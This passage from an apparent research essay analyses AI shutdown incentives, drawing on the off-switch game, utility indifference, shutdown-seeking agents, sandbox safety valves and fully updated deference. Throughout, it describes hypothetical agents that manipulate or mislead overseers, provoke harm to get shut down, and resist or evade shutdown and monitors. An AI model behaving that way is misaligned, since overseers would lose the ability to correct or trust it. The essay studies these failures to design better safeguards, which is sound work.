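In this model, the agent can raise its chance of continuing to at most the overseer's initial confidence divided by the confidence they require. If they required 95%, that maximum would be only 52.6%, for an influence of 0.026. If they required more than about 98%, the influence would be too small to justify a cost of 2 in the running example. An overseer this demanding would still approve every harmless plan if the tests were thorough, but in practice even the best tests usually leave some doubt, so the overseer would also stop many harmless plans.

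A credulous overseer is much easier to influence than a rational one. A rational overseer's confidence after the tests must on average equal their confidence before them, so tests that reassure in some cases must cause alarm in others. A credulous overseer takes a pass at face value, without asking how easy the tests were, so the agent can choose tests that every plan passes and raise its chance of continuing to 1. Its influence is then 0.5, and the most it would give up to manipulate the overseer rises from 37.5 to 50.

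Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide a result. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the sender can sometimes replace the official report with a message of its choice, and the receiver cannot tell when it has. Suppose our agent could replace a share of the test reports with a pass. If the overseer knew this share was above 60%, a pass would not convince them even if the tests were perfect, and they would press every time. Being able to forge reports would then make the agent worse off, unless the overseer was credulous.

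The agent also has to know a good deal about the overseer to choose the right tests. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. If earlier prosecutors persuaded as effectively as possible, only half of those convicted were guilty, or 20% of all defendants, and a new prosecutor could get at most 40% convicted. If earlier prosecutors revealed everything, 40% of defendants were guilty, and a new prosecutor could get up to 80% convicted. An agent that knew only how often its overseer had pressed the button in the past would be similarly unsure of its influence.

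### Honest persuasion

Without any tests, the overseer in this example would always press the shutdown button, because 50% confidence isn't enough. Thorough tests raise the agent's chance of continuing from 0 to 0.5, so an agent that values continuing would give something up to run them. This is another harmless choice that satisfies the inequality for manipulation. But the agent would rather run the lenient tests, which raise the chance to 0.8. The value gap gives it a reason to inform the overseer only as far as doing so improves its chance of continuing.

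Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that might distinguish manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An agent that openly runs thorough tests in order to stay on has both the incentive and the intent, so these don't separate it from a manipulative one. Covertness is more useful, because people who are being persuaded honestly generally know that someone is trying to change their minds. But it is an imperfect sign, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since they can be open and still manipulative. Harm is hard to measure, because we have to know what would have happened otherwise.

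Ward and colleagues suggest detecting intent from behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped once the user had said the word. In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more plausibly refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would imply that it had intended to teach the user.

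Engineers could check whether an agent's reports are meant to prevent shutdown by guaranteeing that nobody will press the shutdown button and seeing whether the reports change. This would reveal the agent's purpose but not whether it is honest, because an agent might also run thorough tests to prevent shutdown. To judge its honesty, engineers would also need to know whether it discloses facts that make shutdown more likely.

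### Would it help to penalise deception?

Soares and colleagues object to penalizing deception because the agent would still have a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

In the lenient tests example, the agent reports every result truthfully, so a penalty on false statements has no effect, however large. If the designers add a penalty for lenient tests, the agent may try to gain an advantage by choosing when to run the tests or which results to present first.

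Even so, what Soares and colleagues call "merely" redirecting the search can help, because each method the designers rule out may leave the agent with a less effective one. If using the best remaining method directly lowers the agent's utility by 2 and shifts the odds by less than one percentage point, the agent in the running example will be honest. The search also takes effort. Penalties may therefore be enough for an agent that is bad at finding loopholes. Soares and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that are better at finding loopholes than people are at foreseeing them, and their argument seems right for those agents.

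Designers could specify the result they want to protect rather than the methods they want to forbid. Carey and Everitt propose an agent that maximises its reward subject to three constraints: it must obey shutdown requests, shutting it down must do no harm, and the overseer must stay vigilant, requesting shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. Any deception that kept the overseer from making a necessary request would violate the last constraint, whether it was an ordinary lie or a trick the designers had not foreseen.

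Carey and Everitt acknowledge a serious difficulty with the fact that "worse" here refers to the overseer's own values. Designers who could specify those values completely would have little need for a shutdown button. The constraint also allows some things we would want to rule out. Carey and Everitt define vigilance relative to the information the overseer has, and an overseer who sees a pass on the lenient tests has no reason to press the button. That overseer still counts as vigilant, even though better tests would have stopped many of the plans the overseer let through.

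I think *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a better reply, because it removes the gain from manipulation instead of penalising attempts to obtain it. It calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part were as it would have been under some default action.

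Suppose the default in the running example is an honest report. The agent then scores a misleading report as if the overseer's beliefs, and hence the chance of a button press, were the same as after the honest one. The misleading report scores 49 and the honest one 50, so the agent is honest. This holds even if the agent knows it can influence the overseer's beliefs, because the score leaves out the effect of that influence.

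The method has drawbacks. An agent with no reason to mislead people may still mislead them as a side effect, and it has no particular reason to keep them informed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. The designers also need a causal model of how the agent's actions affect people, and experiments generally can't establish the necessary effects beyond a single step.

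*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) compared this approach with shielding, in which a monitor replaces an unsafe policy with a safe one. Both eliminated deception in two simple games, and shielding tended to earn more reward. This is some evidence that blocking bad behaviour can work when designers can specify exactly what counts as deception. The experiments didn't test what happens when an agent finds a kind of deception outside the monitor's definition.

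## What happens when the agent values shutdown more than continuing?

If the agent prefers shutdown, it wants the overseer to be alarmed instead of reassured. In the running example, suppose shutdown is worth 120 and continuing is still worth 100. Honesty then has an expected utility of 110. Alarming the overseer enough to raise the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.8 has an expected utility of 115.6, which is 5.6 more than honesty.

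An agent that values shutdown more than continuing would press its own shutdown button if it could reach it. That would make the agent useless but probably wouldn't hurt anyone. If it can't reach the button, it has to get people to press it, and they are meant to do so when the agent behaves badly. Soares and colleagues warn that if the reward for shutdown is high enough, such an agent might do harm on purpose to get shut down.

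### Why the harm could be serious

The agent may not choose a mild provocation, even though $U_N$ presumably gives harmful actions a low score. $U_N$ counts only if nobody presses the button, and a press becomes more likely as the harm gets worse.

Suppose the agent can do something so alarming that the overseer would press the button 98% of the time, and $U_N$ subtracts 60 for it. The expected utility is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 120 = 118.4, so the agent prefers this act to the milder provocation. The penalty would have to exceed 200 for the agent to prefer the milder provocation to this act, and 480 for it to prefer honesty to this act. If the act made the overseer certain to press the button, no penalty in $U_N$ would deter the agent.

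Designers could subtract the penalty in the shutdown branch too. A penalty of 60 in both branches would be more than enough here, but the designers would have to define harm well enough to cover every alarming action the agent could find. Penalties for deception have the same problem.

Threats are also harder to deter than usual. An agent that wants to keep running risks being switched off if it threatens people, but switching off an agent that wants to be shut down rewards the threat. An overseer could remove the incentive to make threats by never shutting the agent down in response to bad behaviour, but would then have to leave a harmful agent running.

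Thorstad's reason for letting agents encourage their own shutdown applies only when continuing would be catastrophic. An agent that always prefers shutdown has an incentive to get its shutdown button pressed even when continuing would be safe, and it may have to create a danger to make that happen.

### The sign of the rewards

Designers could create such an agent by accident. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment and chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. It also receives no more rewards, so death has a value of 0 even though nobody chose that number.

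Martin and colleagues first consider a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. They prove that if its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such a fatal action whenever one is available.

For example, an agent that earns 0.6 per step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, values continuing at 60. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it earns −0.4 per step and values continuing at −40. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does, because all its futures lose the same amount. But the future in which the agent is dead loses nothing, so death goes from the worst outcome to the best. Designers can avoid this by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with the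 others.

AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can never observe its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its present course is safe, and its estimate of the danger on that course eventually falls to zero, whatever the true danger is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. If its rewards are negative, this would give it a reason to switch to those actions.

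Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that valued shutdown more than continuing would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. AIXI is also impossible to compute, so real agents may behave differently.

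### Agents whose only goal is shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop this idea into a full proposal. They would give an agent a single final goal, its own shutdown, and put it in an "unfriendly environment" where it can't reach that goal unless it has a dangerous ability. For instance, designers worried about hacking can lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent can't open by itself unless it can crack the codes. They then offer the agent access to the safe in exchange for work. The agent does the work unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

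The proposal has some advantages. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, and designers could train an agent to seek it by rewarding the agent for pressing a button. Goldstein and Robinson expect this to be considerably easier than training an agent to value both branches equally. An agent that has shut down also can't keep using resources to check that it achieved its goal, as an agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might. Finally, people would learn from the shutdown that a dangerous ability has appeared.

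Goldstein and Robinson divide the manipulation objection into two worries, both of which they regard as problems with the design of the environment. The agent might be unsafe because it would harm people to get them to shut it down. It might also not be useful, because it could get itself shut down so often that people rarely got any work from it.

Goldstein and Robinson imagine an agent that is supposed to produce cute animal pictures but produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The people turn it off, adjust the environment to make this tactic less rewarding, and start again with a new version. One possible adjustment is a "slow shutdown", in which people reduce the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the process. The agent may then find that doing the work is a better way to reach its goal. Goldstein and Robinson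 think critics would have to show that no effective environment is possible, and they doubt that this would be easy.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest separating development from deployment. Developers could use shutdown-seeking agents to test their methods, then use those methods to build agents with other goals for the public. These agents would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agents would also lack the warning system. An agent built to make paperclips would probably value continuing more than shutdown, so it would have the original incentive to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button.

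The animal pictures are a favourable example because the failure does little damage. Designers can learn from a failure only if the agent hasn't done something irreversible to get people to turn it off. The proposal is most convincing for agents too weak to do serious harm and for agents capable enough to open the safe immediately. The difficult case is an agent that can do serious harm but can't open the safe.

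### How slow does a slow shutdown have to be?

An agent whose only goal is shutdown values its work only as a possible way to get shut down. It therefore compares how likely each method is to get it shut down, and how soon.

For example, suppose the agent's task takes 50 steps and has a 90% chance of success, after which people shut the agent down. If the task fails, they never do. A provocation takes 5 steps and always works. If shutdown is worth 1, discounted by how far away it is, the two methods have these values:

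| Discount factor | Do the task | Provoke an immediate shutdown | Provoke a shutdown that takes 100 steps longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.545 | 0.951 | 0.348 |
| 0.999 | 0.856 | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The delay is enough to make the less patient agent do its task, but the more patient agent still prefers provocation unless the delay is longer than 150 steps. No delay would deter a perfectly patient agent, because provocation always gets it shut down eventually, while doing the task sometimes doesn't.

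If the task were certain to succeed, a delay of more than 45 steps would deter any agent that discounts at all. Slow shutdown therefore works best when the agent is confident it can finish its task. It works less well for tasks such as difficult research, where an agent may be unsure of success but quite sure that it can alarm people.

An agent might also find a way around the delay. Before people reduce its computing power, it could start something harmful that would stop only once the agent was completely off. People would then have a reason to finish the shutdown quickly.

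### An easier way out

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a design meant to let any agent with a dangerous ability shut itself down without involving people. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to break out of it and reach a simple, reliable off switch just outside. The agent's primary goal is to shut itself down by pressing this switch. If it can't, it pursues its secondary goal of helping people through a limited channel, such as text messages.

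The designers would provide a way out for each ability that worries them. For unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. For manipulation, they can set puzzles that test how well the agent understands other minds, with the off switch as the reward. Conitzer stresses that these puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people the agent talks to. He also suggests that the website might be enough for manipulation, because an agent that could manipulate people dangerously could surely get someone to visit a web page. The agent might still manipulate someone, but only into clicking a link.

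In the running example, where shutdown is worth 120, suppose that solving a puzzle takes no effort and gives the agent certain access to the switch. The puzzle is then worth 120 to the agent, compared with 115.6 for provocation and 110 for honest work, so the agent solves the puzzle and leaves people alone. Slow shutdown also changes the agent's behaviour, by making provocation less attractive than the task. In both cases the agent still prefers shutdown, and the value gap is unchanged.

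If the agent can't solve the puzzle, it must choose between provoking people, worth 115.6, and honesty, worth 110, so it provokes them. The puzzle therefore protects people only from agents that can solve it. Conitzer responds that if an agent can manipulate people but can't escape the inner sandbox, the designers should weaken the sandbox. He admits that they may get some of these judgements wrong.

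Provocation makes these judgements especially hard. Deceiving someone for months may take more skill than solving a puzzle about other minds, but deleting their files takes much less skill. If the designers make the puzzles easier than deleting files, almost every agent will solve them and shut down before doing any work. A similar earlier proposal, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, suggests that there may be no suitable puzzle, because every puzzle is either easy enough for any useful agent or too hard to stop a dangerous one in time. The overseer could ignore minor provocations and shut the agent down only for serious ones, which usually take more ability. This would let the designers use harder puzzles, but it would also give a frustrated agent a reason to do something serious.

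Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the scheme to prevent people from ever building a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and the following must also hold:

- People test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
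- People then stop building stronger AIs.

The conclusion follows easily because the early shutdown always comes before the dangerous AI. Conitzer presents the argument mainly to show how much it assumes. The first assumption, about the lower level of ability, fails if an agent can cause serious harm before it can solve any of the puzzles.

People may well violate the last one. Conitzer worries that developers will respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the agent, because they want the work done. This would make the harmless way out harder while leaving provocation as easy as before. In the running example, the agent would switch to provocation as soon as it could no longer solve the puzzle.

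Even if a scheme works for years, the agent might suddenly discover how to shut itself down after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves. These would also reduce the time the agent wastes trying to escape, since it would soon be better off giving up and doing its job.

Conitzer hopes that designers can add a shutdown goal to other safety measures as a backup. He accepts that they can't prove it would never do harm, since an unexpectedly powerful AI might have been good for us if it had stayed on. A more ordinary concern is that if the other measures had produced an agent content to do its work, adding the shutdown goal would give it a reason to alarm people into shutting it down.

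### Learning the wrong version of the goal

So far we have assumed that training gives the agent the goal its designers intended. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value the pressing itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure in which the agent learns to value steps towards shutdown and may stay on indefinitely to take more of them.

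An agent could also value its own shutdown but have a strange idea of what shutdown involves. Goldstein and Robinson note that if it regarded all copies and similar versions of itself as a single agent, it might try to destroy the world to make sure none of them was still running. An easily accessible off switch wouldn't satisfy this agent, because pressing it would stop only one copy.

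## Does the incentive vanish if the agent treats a shutdown request as information?

In the models so far, designers choose how much the agent values shutdown, and the agent learns nothing about the quality of its work when someone presses the shutdown button. An alternative is an assistance agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's preferences without being sure what they are. This agent treats a shutdown request as evidence that it is about to do something the overseer doesn't want.

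### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this with a single plan. The plan is worth $U$ to the overseer, who knows this value, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the overseer to either allow it or switch the agent off. Switching off is worth 0, and the agent's payoff always equals the overseer's.

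Let $G$ be the expected gain from the cases where the plan is good, and $L$ the expected loss from the cases where it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Carrying out the plan immediately is worth $G - L$. If the overseer always judges correctly, waiting is worth $G$, because the overseer stops every bad plan. The agent's incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is therefore

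$$\Delta = G - \max(G - L,\, 0) = \min(G, L).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

For example, suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then $G$ is 6 and $L$ is 4. Carrying out the plan is worth 2, and letting a perfect judge decide is worth 6.

The result depends on the overseer's decision being connected to the plan's value. If lightning might switch the agent off, waiting for it would never be better than the agent's best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two effects for an agent whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

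$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the overseer allows a plan of value $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as plans get better, and $C$ is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the overseer's judgement, which grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overruling were unrelated to the plan's merits.

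Designers can't exploit this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. An agent that ignores good evidence about what people want will propose worse plans. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful.

### How often can the overseer be wrong?

Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$, or $6 - 10\varepsilon$ in the example. Carrying out the plan is still worth 2, so waiting stops being worthwhile at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. In general, the agent prefers waiting to acting when

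$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, this fraction is the probability that the plan is bad, so the agent defers as long as the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

The limit can be much lower when the agent thinks a mistaken action would do little damage. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking, even though it thinks there is a 10% chance that she doesn't want the hotel. This is because an unwanted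 booking would lose only 5 on average, while a mistaken refusal would lose 45.

An agent is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But the agent relies on its own estimates to decide whom to treat like the toddler.

An overseer may also appear less reliable than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who must choose between options they can't compare. These people may choose differently on different occasions, and an agent that assumes they always have a preference will mistake this inconsistency for error. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the agent should allow for people having no preference between some options.

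### A reason to keep the overseer informed

As long as the overseer's judgement is the agent's best evidence, the agent has a reason to make that judgement more accurate. Suppose an overseer who reads a brief summary of the plan in the example is wrong 20% of the time, and one who reads a full report is wrong 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 4 with the summary and 5.5 with the report, so the agent would give up to 1.5 to write the report. If it instead misled the overseer into approving every plan, waiting would be worth only 2, the same as not asking.

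The same holds for the choice between thorough and lenient tests. The overseer in that example needed to be 62.5% confident that a plan was harmless, which is the right threshold if a harmless plan is worth 3 and a harmful one −5. An assistance agent expects 1.5 from thorough tests and 0 from lenient ones, so it chooses the thorough tests even though they reduce its chance of continuing from 0.8 to 0.5.

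Treating a shutdown request as information improves on penalties for deception. The agent doesn't have to be barred from particular methods of persuasion, because misleading the overseer would defeat the agent's own purpose.

The agent's reason to be honest can disappear as it becomes more confident. Suppose it believes the plan is good with probability 0.95, while the overseer still errs 10% of the time. Waiting is worth 8.5, and a message that guarantees approval is worth 9. The agent gains 0.5 by manipulating the overseer, and it believes it is doing so for the overseer's benefit.

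### When the two sides know different things

The original game assumes that the overseer knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and an AI assistant has obtained code to do it. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

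| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits but can't say what kind of code it has. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person agrees. This policy is worth 1 overall.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. This policy is worth 7/4, the best the two can do. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares completely, because it has no other way to use what it knows.

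If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person would run it only in the two good cases, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed never needs to bypass the person. But they also construct games in which a partial improvement, such as giving the person more information or letting the assistant send one more message, makes the assistant defer less often.

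One of their results bears directly on manipulation. If a person decides only from what they observe and infers nothing from the assistant's choice to wait, giving that person more information can make the outcome worse for both sides, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep them less informed. For example, suppose an overseer shuts the agent down whenever a warning light comes on. If the agent has checked and knows that today's warning is false, but the overseer doesn't take this into account, the agent serves the overseer's interests by covering the light.

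### An assistance agent that manipulates

Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent manipulates the overseer and still does what the overseer wants. The overseer has one of three equally likely preferences, and the agent has to choose the matching action. If the agent is honest, the overseer reports their preference accurately. If the agent manipulates them, the report shifts by one place, so an overseer who wants the first action asks for the second, and so on.

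An agent that knows about the shift can reverse it and still choose the right action. In this example, honesty has an expected utility of 2/3, while manipulating the overseer and then decoding the report has a higher expected utility. Because the agent gets the preference right in both cases, the difference must come from the manipulation itself. The agent therefore manipulates, even though its only aim is to benefit the overseer.

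The agent's plan can fail if its model of the overseer is wrong. If the overseer is actually immune to the manipulation, the agent "corrects" an accurate report and chooses the wrong action. Its expected utility is then −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. The honest policy gets 2/3 whether or not the overseer can be manipulated.

The example is contrived, because few real manipulations distort a person's answers in a way that lets the agent recover the original ones. But it shows that the agent has reason to be honest only to preserve the information it needs. If it can get that information from a manipulated overseer, it may have no reason to leave their judgement intact. The overseer's instructions then no longer mean what they appear to mean, so the overseer depends entirely on the agent to interpret them.

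### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off-switch game gives the agent only one source of information about the plan, the overseer's decision. If there were other sources, the agent might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the point that whether an agent defers depends on where else it can get the same information, as well as on how well calibrated its beliefs are.

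Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an agent thinks that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which one. It begins to pursue the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first function is wrong, but can't tell which of the other two is right. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right one, perhaps less skilfully than it could.

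Suppose people would achieve 6 by themselves, while the agent would achieve 4 by compromising between the two remaining functions. Shutdown is then better than compromising. But the agent could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If it expects to achieve 9 this way, the value gap is 3 in favour of continuing, which gives the agent a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the button.

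If the agent had to act on its current beliefs, its uncertainty would make it defer. But it can foresee that it will know more later, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything.

Designers might try to make the agent believe that it can't learn the right function by observation. Arbital points out that this belief conflicts with the agent's reason for deferring, which is that it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right function. If their behaviour does reflect it, the agent can learn the function by watching them.

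How serious this is depends on what the agent would eventually learn. An agent that came to understand people's preferences perfectly would be right to trust itself, and shutting it down would be a loss for everyone. *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* defends building agents that are uncertain about what people want. In a comment on that post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the disagreement is about what happens once the agent has all the evidence. Uncertainty doesn't keep the agent correctable at that point, so designers still need a learning procedure that arrives at the right answer. Many researchers doubt that they can specify one and want a shutdown button because it might save them from having to.

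The objection seems to show that uncertainty can delay the incentive to manipulate while the agent learns, which may be useful. But it can't protect people from an agent that learns the wrong thing and becomes confident in it.

### Starting from the wrong assumptions

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates how an agent might learn the wrong thing. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It has a reason to listen to people about colours, but if it has never considered that they might not want paperclips, it can't learn this from their protests.

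*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a precise example of the problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's preferences from their behaviour. The agent in the example can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and which one is correct depends on a preference that only the person knows. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which would make the agent think the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

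The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which makes the average result negative, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

Letting the person request a shutdown partway through doesn't help. The faulty agent can still treat the request as evidence about the person's preference, but it considers only two possibilities and would rather continue under both. The true value, −50, is not one of them, so no request can persuade the agent of it.

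In a second version, the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on request. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it does something else, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can take a route where the button doesn't work, it takes that route and the average becomes negative again. The agent has the same reason to avoid its shutdown routine as an agent with a fixed goal has.

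Carey argues that a safeguard should rely on as little as possible, such as one small piece of code that engineers have verified. In the off-switch game, the agent's incentive to allow shutdown relies on all its assumptions about what people might want. A shutdown button that works only when those assumptions are right is a poor backup, because people are most likely to need it when the assumptions are wrong.

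### What changes after a request?

Thorstad thinks critics of shutdown measure the wrong preference. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but would rather drop it once he asks. Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent's preferences about the button when nobody has asked it to shut down. According to Thorstad, a request is a credible warning that continuing could be catastrophic, and it also makes continuing disobedient. An agent that cares about people's preferences would take both into account.

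The warning can reverse the agent's preference. Suppose an agent thinks its plan is worth 100 if it goes well but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000. If shutdown is worth 0, the value gap is 89 in favour of continuing. Suppose also that the overseer requests shutdown in 95% of catastrophic cases and 5% of harmless ones. After a request, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to about 16%, and the value of continuing falls to about −77, so the agent now prefers to shut down.

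This also removes the incentive to prevent the request. Leaving the overseer free to decide is worth 93.6 to the agent, compared with 89 if it made sure no request ever came. The original gap of 89 would therefore be a misleading measure of the agent's incentive to manipulate people.

The incentive vanishes only if a shutdown request raises the agent's estimate of catastrophe enough. If the overseer requested shutdown in 20% of harmless cases, a request would raise the probability of catastrophe to only 4.6%. Continuing would still be worth about 50, so the agent would have a reason to prevent the request. An agent that began with a catastrophe estimate of one in 10,000 would also have a reason to prevent it, even if the overseer's false alarms stayed at 5%, because it would still value continuing at 98 after a request.

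Thorstad's point about disobedience offers less protection against manipulation. Suppose the agent in the running example, with shutdown worth 0, dislikes disobedience so much that it always complies with a shutdown request. It still does better by misleading the overseer than by being honest, because misleading the overseer makes a request less likely without disobeying one. To rule this out, the agent would also have to care about how the overseer decides.

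Benavoli and colleagues also make the agent's preference for shutdown depend on the instruction. They argue that designers must give the instruction absolute priority over the task so that no possible gain makes evasion acceptable. The agent may still have a reason to influence which instruction it receives.

Thorstad grants that his opponents could answer him by showing that agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He argues that these assumptions need their own defence, and that ignoring a warning of catastrophe is a much larger failure than sometimes not doing what we want. This demand is fair, because Carey's sign error shows how such confusion could arise but not how likely it is. Thorstad also considers only catastrophes, and an agent could do considerable harm short of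 one while believing that the overseer was overreacting.

Neth argues that uncertainty does not guarantee deference. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An advanced agent may also doubt that it will always update correctly, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Either agent can have a reason not to find out what the overseer thinks.

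Even an agent that always values information may refuse to defer. If Alice's answers in the hotel example are misleading 2% of the time, asking her and doing as she says is worth slightly less than 40 to Rob. Asking her and then making his own decision is worth exactly 40, because he books the hotel whatever she answers. Whether Rob should trust Alice depends on his initial beliefs about her preferences, and designers may find those beliefs as hard to specify correctly as the preferences.

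Neth accepts that an agent might still defer in most cases, but thinks that defenders of the approach have to show that it would. People often send misleading signals about what they want, and one failure to defer could have irreversible effects. He borrows another of Russell's examples, in which an AI's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people won't mind, it will go ahead without asking them.

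## Does making the two branches equal in value stop the manipulation?

Utility indifference is meant to remove the agent's reason to manipulate its overseer. It adds compensation to the shutdown branch so that both branches always have the same expected value.

Paying a taxi driver for a changed destination works in a similar way. Suppose a trip to the airport earns the driver $60 and a trip to the station earns $20. If a passenger going to the airport might switch to the station, the driver has a reason to talk them out of it. If the passenger promises to make up the $40 difference, the driver earns $60 either way and can leave the decision to them. The passenger also has to deduct $30 if the new destination would normally earn the driver $90, so that the driver has no reason to suggest it.

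### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues add a term $f$ to the shutdown branch of the joined function:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if the overseer does not press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if the overseer presses} \end{cases}$$

They choose $f$ so that the branches have equal expected value after any first action the agent might take:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

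The $U_N$ part is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, which removes the reason to prevent a press. The $U_S$ part is a penalty that cancels the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes the reason to cause a press.

The penalty $f$ depends only on the agent's first action, so it is a constant once the overseer has pressed the button. Adding a constant to a utility function changes no choices, so after a press the agent does whatever maximises $U_S$, which means that it shuts down (Theorem 3). The definition of $f$ is therefore not circular, even though $f$ is defined in terms of what the agent would do after a press and the agent maximises a function that contains $f$.

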